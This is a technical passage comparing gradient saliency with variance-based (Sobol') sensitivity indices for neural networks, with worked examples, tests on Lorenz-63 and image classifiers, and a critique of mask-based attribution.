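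For one type of network, Demyanenko and colleagues derived a formula. The network has a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. As the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples all grow in proportion, the mean dimension for an odd activation function such as tanh approaches

D = 1 + (a − b)·q/V,

where a is the mean squared slope of the activation function for a standard normal input, b is its mean squared value, and q is the mean squared output weight.

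The same limit also gives the mean squared gradients. With standard normal inputs, their sum is

Σ ν_i = a·q + (V − b·q),

and dividing by V gives the formula for D again. The gradient upper bounds therefore add up to exactly the mean dimension. Since no bound can be below its index, any total looseness must vanish relative to V. As with ridge functions of many inputs, each input moves every hidden unit only slightly.

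In the Ishigami function, by contrast, a single input can take the output through two full cycles. Image classifiers have many inputs, which should help, but training also changes their first layers and may concentrate weight on a few pixels. The calculation also assumes independent inputs, so it gives little information about a network's slopes in directions where real images hardly vary.

### Tests against physics and accuracy

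Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared saliency with a different standard, the true derivatives of a known system. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions that describe a simplified flow of heated fluid. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units to predict the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead. The network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance on test data. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one without using the network.

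They built three references from these derivatives: the derivatives themselves for saliency, a version multiplied by the inputs for gradient × input and related methods, and a version averaged along a path for integrated gradients and Shapley values. At 500 sampled points, nearly all methods matched their own reference well, with magnitude correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. The exception was a method that passes on only positive contributions. Correlations with the wrong reference were 0.19 to 0.33. Signs distinguished the references less clearly, with agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 for the right reference and 0.65 to 0.76 for the wrong one.

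The solutions circle within two stable lobes and occasionally cross the unstable region between them. The network's forecasts were more accurate in the lobes, but its derivatives often agreed better with the physics in the unstable region. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the network learned the dynamics better in the unstable region, though their measure of error may contribute to this pattern. Small changes in that region grow mainly in one direction, so a network that gets this direction right already scores well. The data also lie close to a thin surface, so they hardly constrain the derivatives perpendicular to it.

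The reference standard here is physical knowledge of local derivatives. A perfect score would mean that the network's mean squared gradients equal those of the real system, but ranking the inputs by these values could still give the wrong order of total effects, as it does for the Ishigami function.

Errors in the network's slopes would further distort gradient-based estimates of sensitivity. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026) in which GraphCast, a neural weather model, overestimated sensitivities to moisture by an order of magnitude relative to a conventional model. Slopes ten times too steep make the mean squared gradient a hundred times too large.

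Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, challenge the use of gradients more directly. They argue that gradients measure a model's sensitivity to a feature, which is different from the feature's importance. Their experiments show that gradients do not necessarily identify the features responsible for a prediction. This result does not test the gradient bound, which concerns a feature's share of variance rather than its importance for a prediction.

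A third standard is loss of accuracy, which permutation importance measures by shuffling one input across the examples and recording how much the model's performance falls. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) compared it with gradient saliency and Shapley values in networks that classify three-dimensional spaces from long series of integers. They trained a second network to reproduce the classifier's logits from named mathematical features, and applied the three methods to this second network. They concluded that in some tasks the classifier relied on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the space, as a rough substitute for the determinant that defines the right answer. In those tasks, a method that ranked the determinant as most important would agree with the known mathematics but misdescribe the network.

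Permutation importance and total effects agree exactly in one case. If performance means squared error and the prediction errors average to zero at every input, shuffling input i raises the error by 2·T_i^m, twice the marginal total effect. With classification accuracy, the two can disagree completely. Suppose that x_1 is −1 or 1 with equal probability and gives the true class, that x_2 is uniform between −3 and 3, and that a classifier decides by the sign of

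z = 4·x_1 + x_2.

The total-effect index of x_2 for z is 3/19, or about 0.16. But x_2 never changes the sign of z, so shuffling it does not reduce accuracy.

### Sobol' attribution with masks

Some studies measure sensitivity to inputs other than pixels. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) computes total-effect indices for single neurons, with the inputs being image alterations of the kind used to enlarge training sets. In the main-effect study of analog networks by Portone and colleagues, the inputs were noisy weights, about 200,000 in the larger case.

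The best-known method of this kind uses masks on one image. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divide an image into an 11 by 11 grid and give each of the 121 patches a random number m_j between 0 and 1. A pixel in patch j then takes the value

m_j·x_i + (1 − m_j)·μ,

where μ is a baseline, usually black. At m_j = 1 the patch is intact, and at 0 it is blank. They run the network on many masked copies and use Jansen's formula to estimate the total-effect index of each m_j. With 32 base samples, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network per image. No gradients are needed, so the method also works on networks whose internals are hidden.

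The resulting maps were tested by deleting pixels from 2,000 photographs, from most to least important, and averaging the score of the predicted class during the deletion. A lower average means the map ranked influential pixels higher.

| Order of deletion | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Saliency | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
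| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Total-effect indices of masks | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

The mask indices beat plain saliency on all four networks, though barely on EfficientNet, and lost to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three. In a second test, Fel and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For VGG16 on one collection of photographs, the pixel fell inside the box in 87.7 per cent of cases with masks and 76.3 per cent with saliency. Always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6 per cent. The first test measures the drop in one prediction and the second measures agreement with human judgement, so neither uses variance over a dataset as its standard.

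Although the method uses the formula for total-effect indices, its inputs are the 121 masks, and their distribution covers only dimmed versions of one image. A linear model shows how much this matters. Let f = x_1 + x_2 with independent standard normal inputs, so each input has a total-effect index of ½ over the dataset. Treat each input as a patch with a baseline of zero. The masked output is m_1·x_1 + m_2·x_2, and the index of the first mask is

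x_1² / (x_1² + x_2²).

The mask indices are 0.94 and 0.06 for the data point (2, 0.5), and 0 and 1 for (0, 1). The saliency is 1 for both inputs everywhere, which correctly reflects their equal importance over the dataset. The mask indices are also correct, but they measure the inputs' importance at each data point.

Averaging the mask indices over the dataset does not generally give the total-effect index. For the function x_1 + 2·x_2, the total-effect index of x_2 is 4/5, but its mask index averages 2/3. Each image contributes equally to this average, whereas the total-effect index gives more weight to points where the output is far from its mean. With a black baseline, a black patch always has a mask index of zero, even if brightening it would change the prediction.

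The distribution of the masks also affects the results. For text, Fel and colleagues remove a word when its random number falls below 0.5, so each mask removes about half the words. On film reviews classified by the language model BERT, deleting words in the order given by the mask indices scored 0.662, where lower is again better, while ranking words by removing them one at a time scored 0.531. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, so that the masks removed far fewer words, improved the mask method's score to 0.527 on the same network and reviews. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a later method, COCKATIEL, which applies masks to concepts extracted from a text classifier's internal representation, so its indices also depend on the choice of concepts.

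A like-for-like comparison with gradients is possible, but it requires the gradient with respect to the masks. By the chain rule, the slope along m_j is the sum of (x_i − μ)·g_i over the pixels in patch j, with each g_i computed at the masked image. If the masks are independent and uniform and the network is continuous and piecewise smooth, then the part of the variance that involves m_j is at most

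(1/π²)·E[(Σ (x_i − μ)·g_i)²].

The saliency map that Fel and colleagues used for comparison instead takes the gradient at the intact image. Because of the saturation that Sundararajan and colleagues found, this gradient can be small even though the gradient is large at some of the dimmed copies.
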